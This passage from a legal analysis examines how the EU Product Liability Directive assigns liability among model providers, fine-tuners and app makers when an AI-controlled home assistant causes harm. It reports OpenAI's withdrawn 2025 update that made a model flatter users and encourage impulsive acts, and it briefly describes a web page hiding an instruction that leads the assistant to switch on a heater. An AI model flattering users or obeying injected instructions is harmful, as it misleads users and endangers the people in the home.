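| November 2026 | Slight, March 2027 | 1985 rules | Probably available | November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Substantial, September 2027 | Directive | Not available | September 2027 |
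| January 2027 | Slight, March 2027 | Directive | Not available | January 2027 |
| January 2027 | Substantial, September 2027 | Directive | Not available | September 2027 |

The size of the update affects only the date in the last column for the January 2027 model, but for the November 2026 model it may determine whether the family receives anything from the provider. For some years, providers will therefore have an incentive to describe changes to their older models as small.

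The gap is narrower where an app maker builds a new product on an old model. If the assistant first went on sale in February 2027, the Directive covers it, and the family's claim concerns a defect in that assistant. The provider could object that its model dates from November 2026. The Directive sets no separate starting date for components, and the assistant's date seems the more natural one to use, but a provider with 300,000 euros at stake would have reason to dispute it.

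### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The case for tying liability to control depends on the assumptions that providers can quickly change a model for everyone who uses it, and that they know much more about the change than anyone else. An episode in April 2025 supports both. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

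OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company adjusts a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which the training system scores the model's answers and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but together they weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

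OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but no test required for release measured it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on deliberate misuse. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the user results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

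OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them could have made either change.

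OpenAI told ChatGPT users that something had changed. Its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April mentioned better timing in saving memories, improved problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported a post by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, saying that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Neither the notes nor Altman's post mentioned the new score based on users' ratings, and someone reading the notes could not have predicted the flattery. OpenAI later admitted that its notes had said too little and that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. At first the update reached only ChatGPT, not the products that developers had built on OpenAI's models.

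A setting that OpenAI changed by accident in 2026 comes closer to the silent-update case. On 10 January the company shortened how long its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spends on a question at the lower settings. It also unintentionally shortened the time at the "extended" setting, which users choose when they want more careful answers. According to its release notes, OpenAI corrected the mistake 25 days later, on 4 February. Under the Directive it would not matter that nobody intended the change, or that the weights probably stayed the same.

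OpenAI's accounts mention no injury, and the Directive does not cover the 2025 release. But if a provider repeated the April 2025 mistake with a model released in 2027, and a user suffered a medically recognised psychological illness, the provider's control would be beyond dispute, so the later-defect defence would fail. The state-of-knowledge defence would also be difficult, since the provider's own testers had sensed the problem and it became obvious within two days of ordinary use. The withdrawal would count as evidence, because Article 7(2)(g) requires courts to consider a company's own safety interventions, although under recital 34 it would not create a presumption of a defect. The user would still have to show that flattery made the product unsafe and that it caused the illness, and the control rule would not help with either.

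### Refused updates, retired models and the duty to update

Under Recital 51, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if installing it was beyond the manufacturer's control, for example because the owner did not install it. The exception makes sense for an assistant whose software runs on the owner's device. If the owner ignores a correction and the house burns down, the manufacturer can again argue that the product was safe when it went on sale. It cannot use the owner's refusal to excuse a defect that existed from the beginning, although a court may reduce the owner's compensation if the owner was at fault. The owner's carelessness would normally not affect a guest's compensation.

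The exception rarely helps the provider of a hosted model, because users have nothing to install. An app maker may insist on keeping an older, unchanging version for stability, and the provider may agree. But that version still runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can correct it or switch it off. A provider that knows the version is dangerous and keeps supplying it can hardly claim to have no control over it.

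Providers also need to be free to retire models. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and in March it automatically moved existing conversations with its GPT-5.1 models to their successors. The Directive does not oblige a company to keep a model running. Withdrawal ends the provider's control, and a withdrawn model can no longer take actions such as switching on a heater. If the provider redirects requests to a newer model, as OpenAI did, it is supplying that model and answers for its defects. If it stops serving requests altogether, and an assistant leaves a heater running because it no longer receives a reply, the app maker is the more likely defendant. Under Recital 17, a product that becomes unsafe when its internet connection fails may be defective, and losing access to a model is similar.

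However, the rule makes old versions more expensive to keep. A provider that hosts a version from 2027 until 2032 has to follow five more years of research into its flaws, because each flaw that becomes discoverable weakens the state-of-knowledge defence. Some providers may respond by retiring versions sooner, which forces app makers to move to models that behave differently. Supporters of the rule can answer that a provider unwilling to keep an old model safe should not supply it to households, but app makers who value stability will still bear part of the burden.

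The objection best supported by the text is that the Directive creates no duty to update, as the last sentence of Recital 51 states. A provider could argue that it cannot be liable for failing to do something the law does not require. Wagner finds the recital's statement puzzling. He argues that if a manufacturer must pay for the harm that results from a missing safety update, it has a duty to supply the update for liability purposes. The injured person cannot use the Directive to demand the update itself, which would require a contract or another law.

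The EU has put at least part of that duty in the Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation on the security of products with digital elements. According to a passage of the Act's preamble, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*, a manufacturer may be liable under the Directive for a lack of security updates, but the obligation to provide them belongs in the Act. Recital 51 can likewise be read as identifying which law imposes the duty, not as giving a defence to a company that ignores it.

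That answer is complete only for security. The Cyber Resilience Act is about attackers, but a model that mistakes questions for orders has a safety problem even if no attacker is involved. Article 11(2) refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", without limiting them to security updates. The provider could ask the court to add that limit because recital 51 speaks mostly of cybersecurity, but a recital cannot narrow the plain words of an article. A provider that learns of the heater problem and leaves its hosted model uncorrected should therefore expect to pay for the next fire.

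## The view that whoever changes a model answers for the change

Wagner argues that liability should follow control over a risk. If so, the provider of an open-weight model should not be liable for changes that others make to their copies, and the obvious alternative is to hold the modifier liable.

### The case for charging the modifier

Suppose the small company in the fine-tuning case trains the model on 4,000 household requests, each paired with a command to an appliance. None of the examples is a passing remark that calls for no action. The model comes to treat any mention of the heater as an order, so when a guest says "that heater gets awfully hot", the assistant switches it on. The company chose the examples and decided to connect the model to a heater, which the provider had no idea anyone would do. The company could have added a few hundred harmless remarks to the training data,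 or written a few lines of code to require confirmation before heating.

The general reason for this view, given in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), is that a provider is unlikely to predict every change others will make to its model, while a modifier that adapts the model to one field may more easily foresee the resulting risks.

The modifier can also spread the loss. If it sells 20,000 assistants and expects one fire costing 300,000 euros, adding 15 euros to each price covers the cost. A provider that gives its weights away has no price to raise. If 10,000 companies build on its model and one in a thousand causes such a fire each year, a provider liable for those fires would owe 3 million euros a year for products that earn it nothing. Its cheapest response would be to stop publishing weights. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight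 LLMs* (2025) similarly objects that broad duties of care favour closed models because they burden developers who cannot see or control later use the most.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, defends the principle in *Responsibility follows control* (2026), a post on dri.es. He argues that the people who build a product decide which tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval, and that those decisions determine whether it can do harm. He compares this with Drupal, whose developers are not responsible for a fraudulent website that someone runs on their code. The comparison is weaker for accidents than for fraud, because an assistant's mistakes may be partly the fault of a badly trained underlying model. Buytaert accepts this, and holds model developers responsible for how they train, test and release a model.

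### Two ways to become a manufacturer

Article 8(2) of the Directive treats as a manufacturer, and so makes liable, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service. A modification is substantial, roughly, if it changes the product in a way the original manufacturer had not planned for and makes it more dangerous. Recital 39 presents the rule as part of the move towards reusing and refurbishing goods. A workshop that fits stronger heating elements to old kettles and resells them is treated as their manufacturer, but one that only repairs them is not liable under the Directive. The rule also excludes people who modify products privately, because they supply nothing in the course of business. A homeowner who fine-tunes a model for the family's own use therefore does not become a manufacturer, even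 if a guest is burned as a result.

Under Article 11(1)(g), these modifiers are not liable if they prove that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. Suppose a company buys finished assistants, fine-tunes their language model on Austrian dialect and resells them under the original maker's name. A fire starts because the original maker's code fails to respond to the command "off". The reseller can show that its fine-tuning did not affect that code, so the original maker pays.

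The defence is harder to apply within a single model, because a model does not divide neatly into parts. If the original model already treated remarks as orders, a modifier that used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small file to the unchanged weights, can say that the defect lies in those weights. A modifier that retrained all the weights cannot say this, even if the original model had the same defect. It would be strange if liability depended on how the change is stored, and a court could avoid this by asking whether the modification affected the faulty behaviour.

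Someone can also become a manufacturer without modifying a product. Article 4(10) covers whoever develops a product, has someone else make it, or puts their name or trademark on it and so presents themselves as its manufacturer. Recital 36 explains that a name on a product suggests that its owner took part in making it or accepts responsibility for it. The Court of Justice had already read the 1985 rules strictly in *Fennia* (2022), a case about a coffee machine that started a fire in Finland. A subsidiary of Philips had made the machine, which carried the Philips name. The court held that putting the name on the product, or allowing someone else to do so, was enough, and that Philips did not have to present itself as the producer in any other way.

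Companies can therefore take on liability without intending to. Chambers and Partners' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* warns businesses that use AI systems that they can become liable through substantial modification or branding, and describes the risk as moving from the original developer to them. This oversimplifies branding, where the original manufacturer remains liable alongside the company that puts its name on the product.

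Courts will probably limit the defence for unaffected parts to companies that count as manufacturers only because they modified a product. The wording leaves some room for a modifier that also sells under its own name to use the defence, since Article 11(1)(g) applies to any "person that modifies a product as referred to in Article 8(2)". But a company that only puts its own name on a product has no such defence, and it would be odd if it could gain one by also altering the product.

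### The fine-tuning case step by step

The guest who suffered burns can first bring a claim against the small company, provided the home assistant counts as a product rather than a service. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes to decide this by asking who primarily uses the software. A company supplies a product if it gives customers the software as a tool, and provides a service if it uses the software itself to do something for them. The institute, an association of European legal scholars and practitioners, offers this test tentatively until the Court of Justice rules. The household operates the home assistant, so the assistant is clearly a product under this test.

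The answer would be less certain if the small company ran its customers' heating from its own office and used the fine-tuned model in the background. The guest could then rely on *Veedfald* (2001), in which one hospital produced a defective liquid and another, run by the same local authority, used it to treat a patient. The authority was liable for the liquid even though the treatment was a service. By the same reasoning, the company could be liable as the manufacturer of its software. The institute doubts whether the ruling extends to software so interwoven with a service that a court cannot assess them separately.

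The small company is the assistant's manufacturer because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name. The guest does not have to show that the fine-tuning was substantial or that the company was careless. An assistant that turns on a heater in response to a casual remark lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so the defect should be easy to prove.

None of the company's likely defences works. The fault was already in the assistant on the day of sale, and a simple test would have revealed it. The defence for unaffected parts would fail even if a company selling its own product could use it, because the fault came from the training examples. Blaming the provider does not help either, because under Article 8(1) a manufacturer is also liable for damage caused by a defective component it built into its product.

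The guest's claim against the provider, as the maker of a component, depends on whether the original model was already defective. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), propose a comparison. Someone runs the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same inputs and sees which of them produces the harmful output. Suppose the test consists of 1,000 casual remarks about heaters:

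- If the original model never switches the heater on and the fine-tuned one does so 140 times, the modification caused the fault. The provider can show that the defect probably arose after release and outside its control, and the small company pays alone.
- If both models do so about 140 times, the fault was there from the start. The provider is liable for a defective component.
- If the original does so 30 times and the fine-tuned one 140 times, both companies contributed, and Hacker and Holweg would hold both liable for the whole damage.

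The small company sold the assistant, so it stays liable to the guest in all three situations. Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, therefore go too far when they say that liability falls on the original provider where the original model already produces the harmful output. That result shows who caused the fault, but it doesn't remove the company's liability to the guest. When comparing the models, a tester also needs to give the original the assistant's instructions and list of appliances, because without them it cannot switch on a heater and would look safer than it is.

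### Changes that nobody answers for

A change can also leave no one strictly liable. Suppose an app maker sells an assistant that works well, and an independent installer later fine-tunes the copy in one house on 300 sentences in the owner's dialect. The assistant then begins to mistake ordinary remarks for orders. Hacker and Holweg consider fine-tuning with minor adjustments generally insubstantial, unless an assessment of its consequences reveals an increased risk. If a court agrees that this change was minor, the installer is not a manufacturer under Article 8(2). The app maker, which neither made nor approved the change, can argue that the defect arose later and outside its control, and so can the provider. If those arguments succeed, the injured person would have to sue the installer for negligence and face the difficulties of proof that strict liability should remove.

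Even if the change was substantial, the installer might not be liable under Article 8(2), which also requires the modifier to make the product available on the market afterwards or put it into service. It is doubtful whether an installer does either by altering a device the customer already owns. A claimant's better argument may be that the app maker's product was defective from the beginning, because it let anyone retrain a model that controls heaters and did not check the result.

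Under the own-name rule, a company that sells a changed product as its own counts as the manufacturer, however small the change. In the fine-tuning case, the size of the change is therefore irrelevant to the guest's claim against the small company. The company could not rely on the last sentence of recital 39, under which businesses that carry out "repairs or other operations" short of a substantial modification should not be liable. That sentence protects people who work on somebody else's product, and the home assistant is the company's own. A table in Hacker and Holweg's paper indicates that minor fine-tuning does not normally make a company a manufacturer, but this holds only for companies that do not also put their own name on the result.

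The gap is also harmless when a consultancy fine-tunes a model for an app maker, because the app maker builds the model into its own product and is liable for it whether or not the consultancy is too. That leaves a fairly small group of cases in which someone changes a product after its sale without any manufacturer's approval and doesn't sell the result.

### When the provider permits the change

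Article 8(2) applies only to changes outside the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a change is within the provider's control if the provider "authorises or consents to" it. The modifier is then not a manufacturer under Article 8(2), and the provider can no longer argue that the defect came later.

| Change to the provider's model | Modifier a manufacturer under Article 8(2)? | Later-defect defence for the provider? |
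|---|---|---|
| Substantial, without the provider's consent | Yes, if it then supplies the result commercially | Yes |
| Substantial, with consent | No | No |
| Minor, without consent | No | Yes |
| Minor, with consent | No | No |

Under strict liability, the injured person may have nobody to sue if the change was minor and made without consent, or if it was substantial and the modifier does not then supply the result commercially. A modifier that sells the product under its own name is liable whether the change is minor or substantial.

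Fine-tuning through a provider's own service almost certainly counts as a change with consent, because the provider carries out the training itself. The provider might argue that the customer made the change and that it only offered the technical possibility, which is not consent under recital 18. But that recital is about companies that let others connect something to their product without taking part. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) says that whether the original provider or the customer is the one modifying the model depends on the circumstances, and that control over the weights may be an important factor, for example in fine-tuning through an online interface. The guidelines do not govern the Directive, under which the provider's consent is enough even if the customer makes the modification.

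A provider of such a service still has a promising defence under Article 11(1)(f), which exempts a component maker from liability if the defect is attributable to instructions from the manufacturer of the finished product. The 4,000 training examples are arguably such instructions, since they show the provider how the model should behave. The defence should succeed if the examples themselves taught the model to treat remarks as orders, but fail if the examples were sensible and the provider's training method weakened the model's caution, as fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes does.

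Open-weight licences are a harder case because a claimant can argue that general permission to modify a model authorises every fine-tuned version. Recital 18 does not clearly rule out this argument, since its examples of what falls short of consent concern connecting products and components, not modifying them.

The table shows why courts should hesitate to treat every open licence as consent. If they did, no company that modified an open-weight model could ever be a manufacturer under Article 8(2), and a rule written to make modifiers answer for their changes would never apply to the models that are easiest to change. Consent makes more sense as approval of a particular change, or at least of a particular company's changes. On that reading, a provider consents when it reviews and certifies a partner's fine-tuned version, but not when it only posts a general licence.

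Until a court adopts this view, providers have a reason to write narrower licences. According to Williams and colleagues, many providers already forbid attempts to get round a model's safety features. A modifier that breaks such a term cannot claim that the provider authorised the change. But if a licence requires every derived product to carry the provider's name, a claimant could cite *Fennia* and argue that the provider has authorised others to present it as the manufacturer. The provider would answer that a phrase such as "built with" identifies only a component of the product.

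### Open weights and commercial supply

The discussion so far assumes that the Directive applies to the original model's provider. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". Under recital 14, free and open-source software has openly shared source code, and anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute it.

Many open-weight models do not fit that description. A letter to the Commission on the website of the Open Source Initiative (2025), which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, complained that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits using them to train other AI systems. Companies must also negotiate a special licence if their Llama-based products become highly successful. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that, under the Commission's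 AI Act guidelines, a licence is not free and open source if it lacks any one of the rights to access, use, modify or redistribute the model.

It is also unclear what a model's source code is. According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, most open-weight models, including those of Mistral and DeepSeek, do not meet a strict definition that requires their makers to release data as well as weights. The AI Act avoids this difficulty by requiring public weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but the Directive mentions only source code. A provider could argue that its weights are the source code, which would also help it deny that they are a product, but courts may not accept this from a company that advertises a finished model.

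Under the Directive, the licence terms probably matter less than whether the model is supplied commercially. A product is on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of business, so a university that publishes weights under a restrictive licence and earns nothing from them is not liable either, although its model is not open source. Even the most permissive licence does not protect a company that supplies a model commercially. inno3's *Open Source and AI* describes commercial activity as the point where the corresponding exemption in the Cyber Resilience Act ends.

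Supplying a product for free can still be commercial, as when a company hands out products in a sponsoring campaign (Recital 26). Under Recital 14, however, publishing software on an open repository, a public website where developers share their work, does not count as supply on the market unless it happens in the course of a commercial activity.

| Who publishes the weights | Commercial? | Reason |
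|---|---|---|
| A university laboratory, on a public repository | Probably not | No price and no business behind the release |
| A hobbyist who shares a fine-tuned version | No | The same |
| A non-profit foundation | Normally not | Recital 14, unless the foundation supplies the model as a business |
| A company that requires an email address and uses it for marketing | Yes | Personal data count as payment |
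| A company that gives away the weights and sells a hosted version | Probably | The free release promotes the paid one |

EU laws can treat the collection of a downloader's email address differently. Under the AI Act guidelines, a provider may verify who downloads a model as a reasonable safety measure. Under the Directive, collecting the same details makes the supply commercial if the provider uses them for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

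The last row will cause the most argument because it describes many companies that publish capable models. Such a company can argue that the download is free, that recital 14 protects open repositories, and that the hosted version is a separate product. The claimant has the better case, because Article 4(7) expressly covers supply free of charge and a business that releases a model to win customers for its paid services is acting commercially in the ordinary sense. But the wording does not settle the matter, and a company that sells nothing related to the weights it publishes would have a stronger defence.

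*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the Directive applies fully when open-weight models are part of a commercial offering or of products that earn revenue. In the case of products, this is true of the company that sells the product, but not necessarily of whoever published the model. If a university publishes a model without commercial purpose and the small company builds it into the home assistant, recital 15 makes the company liable for defects in the model, and the university does not count as a manufacturer. The guest could claim only against the company, even if the original model made the same mistake 140 times in 1,000.

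The exemption also affects modifiers, because a modification can be substantial under the Directive only if the product was already on the market, and non-commercial open weights never were. Article 8(2) therefore seems not to apply to a company that fine-tunes the university's model and sells the result. The company would instead be the developer of a new product under Article 4(10). It would not have the defence for unaffected parts, so it would also be liable for defects in the university's original work.

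### When the provider is outside the EU

Many providers of foundation models are American or Chinese. The Directive applies to them if their products reach the EU market, but a claimant who wins a judgment in Germany may still have to enforce it in California or Hangzhou. Article 8(1)(c) therefore adds other defendants: the importer of the product or component, the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU and, where there is neither, the fulfilment service provider (a company that stores and dispatches goods for others).

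These rules work well for kettles but badly for downloads. The company that brings a container of kettles into the EU is the importer. When the small company downloads weights from a foreign website, the only possible importer is the small company itself, which is already liable. A fulfilment service provider must offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and a website that stores files hardly does that.

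The authorised representative is a more realistic defendant. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models outside the EU to appoint one before they place a model on the market. The Directive's definition covers anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for a manufacturer, so it probably includes these representatives. A firm that agreed to keep a provider's documents ready for inspectors could then owe a burned guest 300,000 euros. But according to the Commission's guidelines, providers of open-source models do not need a representative unless the model has "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the risks of the most capable models. This exemption removes the extra defendant for many of the models that small companies download and fine-tune.

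Under Article 8(3), a distributor is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, might count as a distributor or as a neutral host. This does not matter in the fine-tuning case, because the small company is in the EU and easy to find. It would matter if a homeowner downloaded a foreign company's model directly and connected it to a heater.

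Whatever the reasons for holding the modifier liable, it is often the only company an injured person can realistically seek compensation from, so its ability to pay matters a great deal.

### Small modifiers and the shortage of cases

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford studied the companies and people who modify foundation models, whom they call downstream developers. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, which allows customers to modify them, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Some of the models on Hugging Face are original and many of Microsoft's customers modify nothing, but there are probably still thousands of downstream developers.

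Developers who modify a model can raise its risk by weakening its safeguards, sometimes unintentionally, or by making it more capable, often for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. But Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of actual harm "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it is hard to prove a particular modification caused a harm, and that journalists report on misuse of AI systems without asking whether anyone had modified the model. Their closest examples are fake pornographic images and political disinformation, some of which probably came from modified image generators. The Directive would rarely cover either, because neither usually involves physical injury, a diagnosed illness or damaged property.

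The scarcity of documented cases weakens claims that modified models are already injuring many people. It does not show that the models are safe, because the difficulty of tracing harm to a modification would also hide real cases. It also leaves insurers with almost no record from which to price the risk.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for providers and modifiers, legal duties on providers to anticipate modification, and duties on modifiers only if harms accumulate. They do not conclude that modifiers should bear the main burden. The duties on modifiers would fall on companies that knowingly weaken a regulated model's safeguards or have other reason to think they have created unacceptable risks. The paper treats tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, as a possible addition, but doubts that injured people could prove that a developer was careless. That doubt applies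 mainly to claims outside the Directive, which does not require such proof.

Their main worry is that many modifiers lack information about the models they change. A company that downloads weights may know little about the original training, and one that fine-tunes through an online service does not even hold the weights. Documentation often does not supply what is missing. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), an examination of Hugging Face, cites earlier research in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, the standard description of a model's uses and limits. Publishers who mention the AI Act often claim in a sentence or two to comply with it, or pass responsibility to users.

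A kettle maker that buys thermostats is liable if they fail, even though it cannot examine how each one was designed. It can test samples, choose a reliable supplier and add a second cut-out. A small company that fine-tunes a model has similar options. Without knowing anything about the weights, it can write code that requires the user's confirmation before the model turns on a heater. The comparison fails for faults that appear only in rare circumstances, because a thermostat has a few ways of failing and a language model has an unknown number. Under strict liability the company pays for those faults too, and whether that is fair depends largely on whether it can recover the money from a provider that knew more.

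The objection about money is stronger. A company with 40,000 euros in assets and no insurance can pay the guest only 40,000 of the 300,000 euros. If the original model was sound, the provider owes nothing, and the guest bears the remaining 260,000. The company also has less reason to be careful. If 30,000 euros of testing would remove a 20 per cent chance of the fire, the testing is worth doing, because it prevents an expected loss of 60,000 euros. But the company can lose at most 40,000, so testing saves it only 8,000 on average, and it will be tempted to skip the tests. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it undermines the argument from incentives for the small companies that do much of the fine-tuning.

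Compulsory insurance would reduce both difficulties, but the Directive does not require it. Article 8(5) allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people whose claims fail because the liable companies are insolvent. Under Article 20, the Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on how the Directive is working, including whether companies can obtain product liability insurance.

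## The view that everyone in the supply chain answers to the injured person

When a small modifier cannot pay, the guest with burns is better off if a second company owes the same money. Some lawyers and legislators would therefore let the injured person claim the whole sum from any liable company, whether provider or modifier, and leave the companies to divide the cost afterwards. Lawyers call this joint and several liability, and the European Parliament and Council adopted it in Article 12(1) of the Directive.

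### Why the injured person should not have to divide the claim

Suppose a court in the silent-update case finds the provider 80 per cent responsible for the fire and the app maker 20 per cent. If each company owed only its own share and the provider went bankrupt, the family would receive 60,000 of its 300,000 euros. Under joint liability it can collect all 300,000 from the app maker, if the app maker has the money. This puts the risk of the provider's bankruptcy on the app maker, which chose the provider and could have checked its finances, rather than on the family, which may never have heard of it.

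The companies are also better placed than the family to argue about how much of the liability each should bear. They have a contract, technical records and staff who understand the model, and they can argue after the family has rebuilt its kitchen. If the family had to prove each company's share first, the app maker and the provider would both gain by blaming each other.

People already expect this from ordinary goods. In an October 2026 European Parliament debate, the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The charger's owner does not have to find out whether the casing or another firm's chip was at fault. Van Sparrentak wanted a new AI liability act because the Commission had withdrawn its 2022 proposal for one.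 Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The Directive already gives a burned guest a claim for compensation, which the AI Act does not.

This principle was already in the 1985 rules, and it has applied in Austria since July 1988, according to JUSLINE's *§ 10 PHG Solidarhaftung*, a copy of the provision on a legal website. Its long use suggests that it works for goods, but is weaker evidence for AI. A car maker can usually dictate terms to its brake supplier, whereas a small app maker usually has to accept a model provider's standard terms.

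### Which companies are liable

The view that everyone in the supply chain is liable to the injured person overstates what the Directive provides. Companies are jointly liable only if each is liable in its own right, and Article 8 sets a separate condition for each kind of company.

| Company | When it is liable | In the silent-update case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the finished product | The product is defective, even if a component is the cause | The app maker |
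| Manufacturer of a component | Its component is defective and made the product defective | The provider |
| Importer | The manufacturer of the product or component is outside the EU | Perhaps the provider's European subsidiary |
| Authorised representative | The same | Whoever holds the provider's written mandate in the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider | The same, and the EU has no importer or representative | Nobody, since a hosted model needs no warehouse |
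| Distributor | The injured person cannot identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor does not name one or its own supplier within a month | The shop that sold the assistant |
| Online platform for consumer sales | As for a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied the product | An app store, in rare cases |

The importer's liability may matter more for hosted models than for downloaded weights, where the small company itself is the only likely importer. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of its contract, customers in the European Economic Area deal with OpenAI Ireland Ltd. A subsidiary that supplies an American model to European app makers arguably places that model on the EU market, which would make it the importer. It would then owe the family the full sum, although it did not train the model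 or decide on the update. The subsidiary could answer that it only signs contracts and sends invoices while its parent supplies the service, but this would be hard to reconcile with a contract in which the subsidiary promises the service. If the family wins on this point, it can enforce its judgment in Ireland without going to California.

### Why the app maker pays for someone else's update

In the silent-update case, the family does not have to show that the app maker did anything wrong. The app maker itself connected the model to the assistant, so under Article 8(1) it is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own code.

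The app maker will argue that the defect arose after release, but this defence fails if the update was within its control. Control includes consent to another company's supply of updates, and Article 4(5) does not require consent to each one. An app maker that requests whichever version the provider currently prefers has consented to future updates, so, odd as it seems, it controls even those it has never heard of.

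An example in recital 50 of the Directive supports this reading. A manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video application, which the buyer has to download from another company's website. If the application becomes defective after the sale, the manufacturers of the television and the application are both liable. The case against the family's app maker is stronger, because it connected the model itself and the family had nothing to download.

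This consent is broader than what courts should read into open-weight licences, because the app maker has invited one known company to keep changing a component of the app and can end the arrangement at any time.

The app maker has a better argument if it requested a fixed, dated version and the provider changed that version anyway, for example by loosening a filter, because the app maker never consented to any update. The family could answer that the hosted model is a related service, which Recital 18 places within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer integrated it, as the app maker did. The app maker would reply that it controlled the connection but not what the provider later did in breach of its promise. The Directive's text gives the family the stronger argument, though that outcome seems harsh on an app maker that paid for an unchanging version.

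German law may be harsher still. The federal government's bill removes the later-defect defence where the manufacturer has kept control of the product and software or a related service caused the defect. A manufacturer that can supply updates has control. Read literally, the bill denies the defence to an app maker that can update its own code, even if the fault lies in another company's model. Under the Directive, the manufacturer loses the defence only if it controls the software or service that caused the defect. German courts have to interpret national law in line with the Directive, so they might not adopt the literal reading.

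The app maker also cannot reduce the family's compensation by blaming an outsider. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction in a web page, and the assistant reads the page and turns on the heater. If the assistant was defective because it obeyed such instructions, the app maker is still liable for the whole loss under Article 13(1), even though the criminal also caused it. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the compensation.

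The app maker could have protected the family without knowing about the update. It could have required confirmation before any heating, or sent the model a few hundred household questions every night and switched off the heater function when the answers changed. These steps would not catch every fault, but the family could not have taken them.

### From the family to the app maker to the provider

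Suppose the app maker pays the family 300,000 euros. Under Article 14, it may then seek recourse from other companies liable for the same damage. The Directive leaves each company's share to national law. A country could split the cost equally, so that the app maker and the provider each bore 150,000 euros.

Under the German bill, each company's share depends on the circumstances, especially on which company mainly caused the damage. The government says this should place the final cost on the manufacturer best able to avoid the defect. In the silent-update case, that is mostly the provider, which made the change and could have tested it. A court might still assign the app maker 20 per cent for letting a language model operate a heater without any check. The app maker could then recover 240,000 euros and would bear the other 60,000.

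The result should be the same if the family claims from the provider first. The provider pays 300,000 and recovers 60,000 from the app maker. The family can also collect part of the money from each, but no more than 300,000 in total. For example, if the app maker has only 40,000, the family can collect that and take the other 260,000 from the provider.

If the provider goes bankrupt before the app maker can recover anything, the app maker bears the full 300,000 euros. If more companies are liable, the others share the missing amount under the German Civil Code. Suppose a consultancy that fine-tuned the model is also liable, and the shares are 50 per cent for the provider, 30 for the consultancy and 20 for the app maker. The other two would split the provider's missing 150,000 euros three to two, so the consultancy would pay 180,000 in total and the app maker 120,000.

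If the app maker and the provider are both bankrupt and no other company is liable, the family depends on any compensation scheme its country has set up. Article 8(5) states a preference for schemes that are not funded by public revenue, but recital 41 leaves the choice of funding to member states.

### When the provider can blame the app maker's design

Under Article 11(1)(f), a component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to the product's design or to the product manufacturer's instructions. Suppose the app maker's code offers the model a command labelled "check heater", but a programming mistake makes the command switch the heater on. When a resident asks whether the heater is on, the model correctly chooses "check heater". The model did what it should, so the app maker pays the family alone and has no recourse against the provider.

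The defence is harder to apply when both companies contributed to the defect, as in the silent-update case. The Directive does not specify whether the defect must be entirely due to the design. If a partial contribution were enough, a provider could escape liability by pointing to any safeguard the app maker had left out, and the family would lose a solvent defendant because of the app maker's carelessness. A court that wants to preserve a role for recourse between the companies should reserve the defence for components that were not themselves defective, and take a careless design into account when it divides the cost.

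Providers can strengthen their position against app makers by telling them how to use a model safely. If a provider's documentation warns against connecting the model to heating equipment without a confirmation step, an app maker that ignores the warning has a weaker claim to recourse against the provider. But the warning doesn't make a defective model safe, so the provider may still owe the family the whole sum.

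### Small software makers that obtain a waiver

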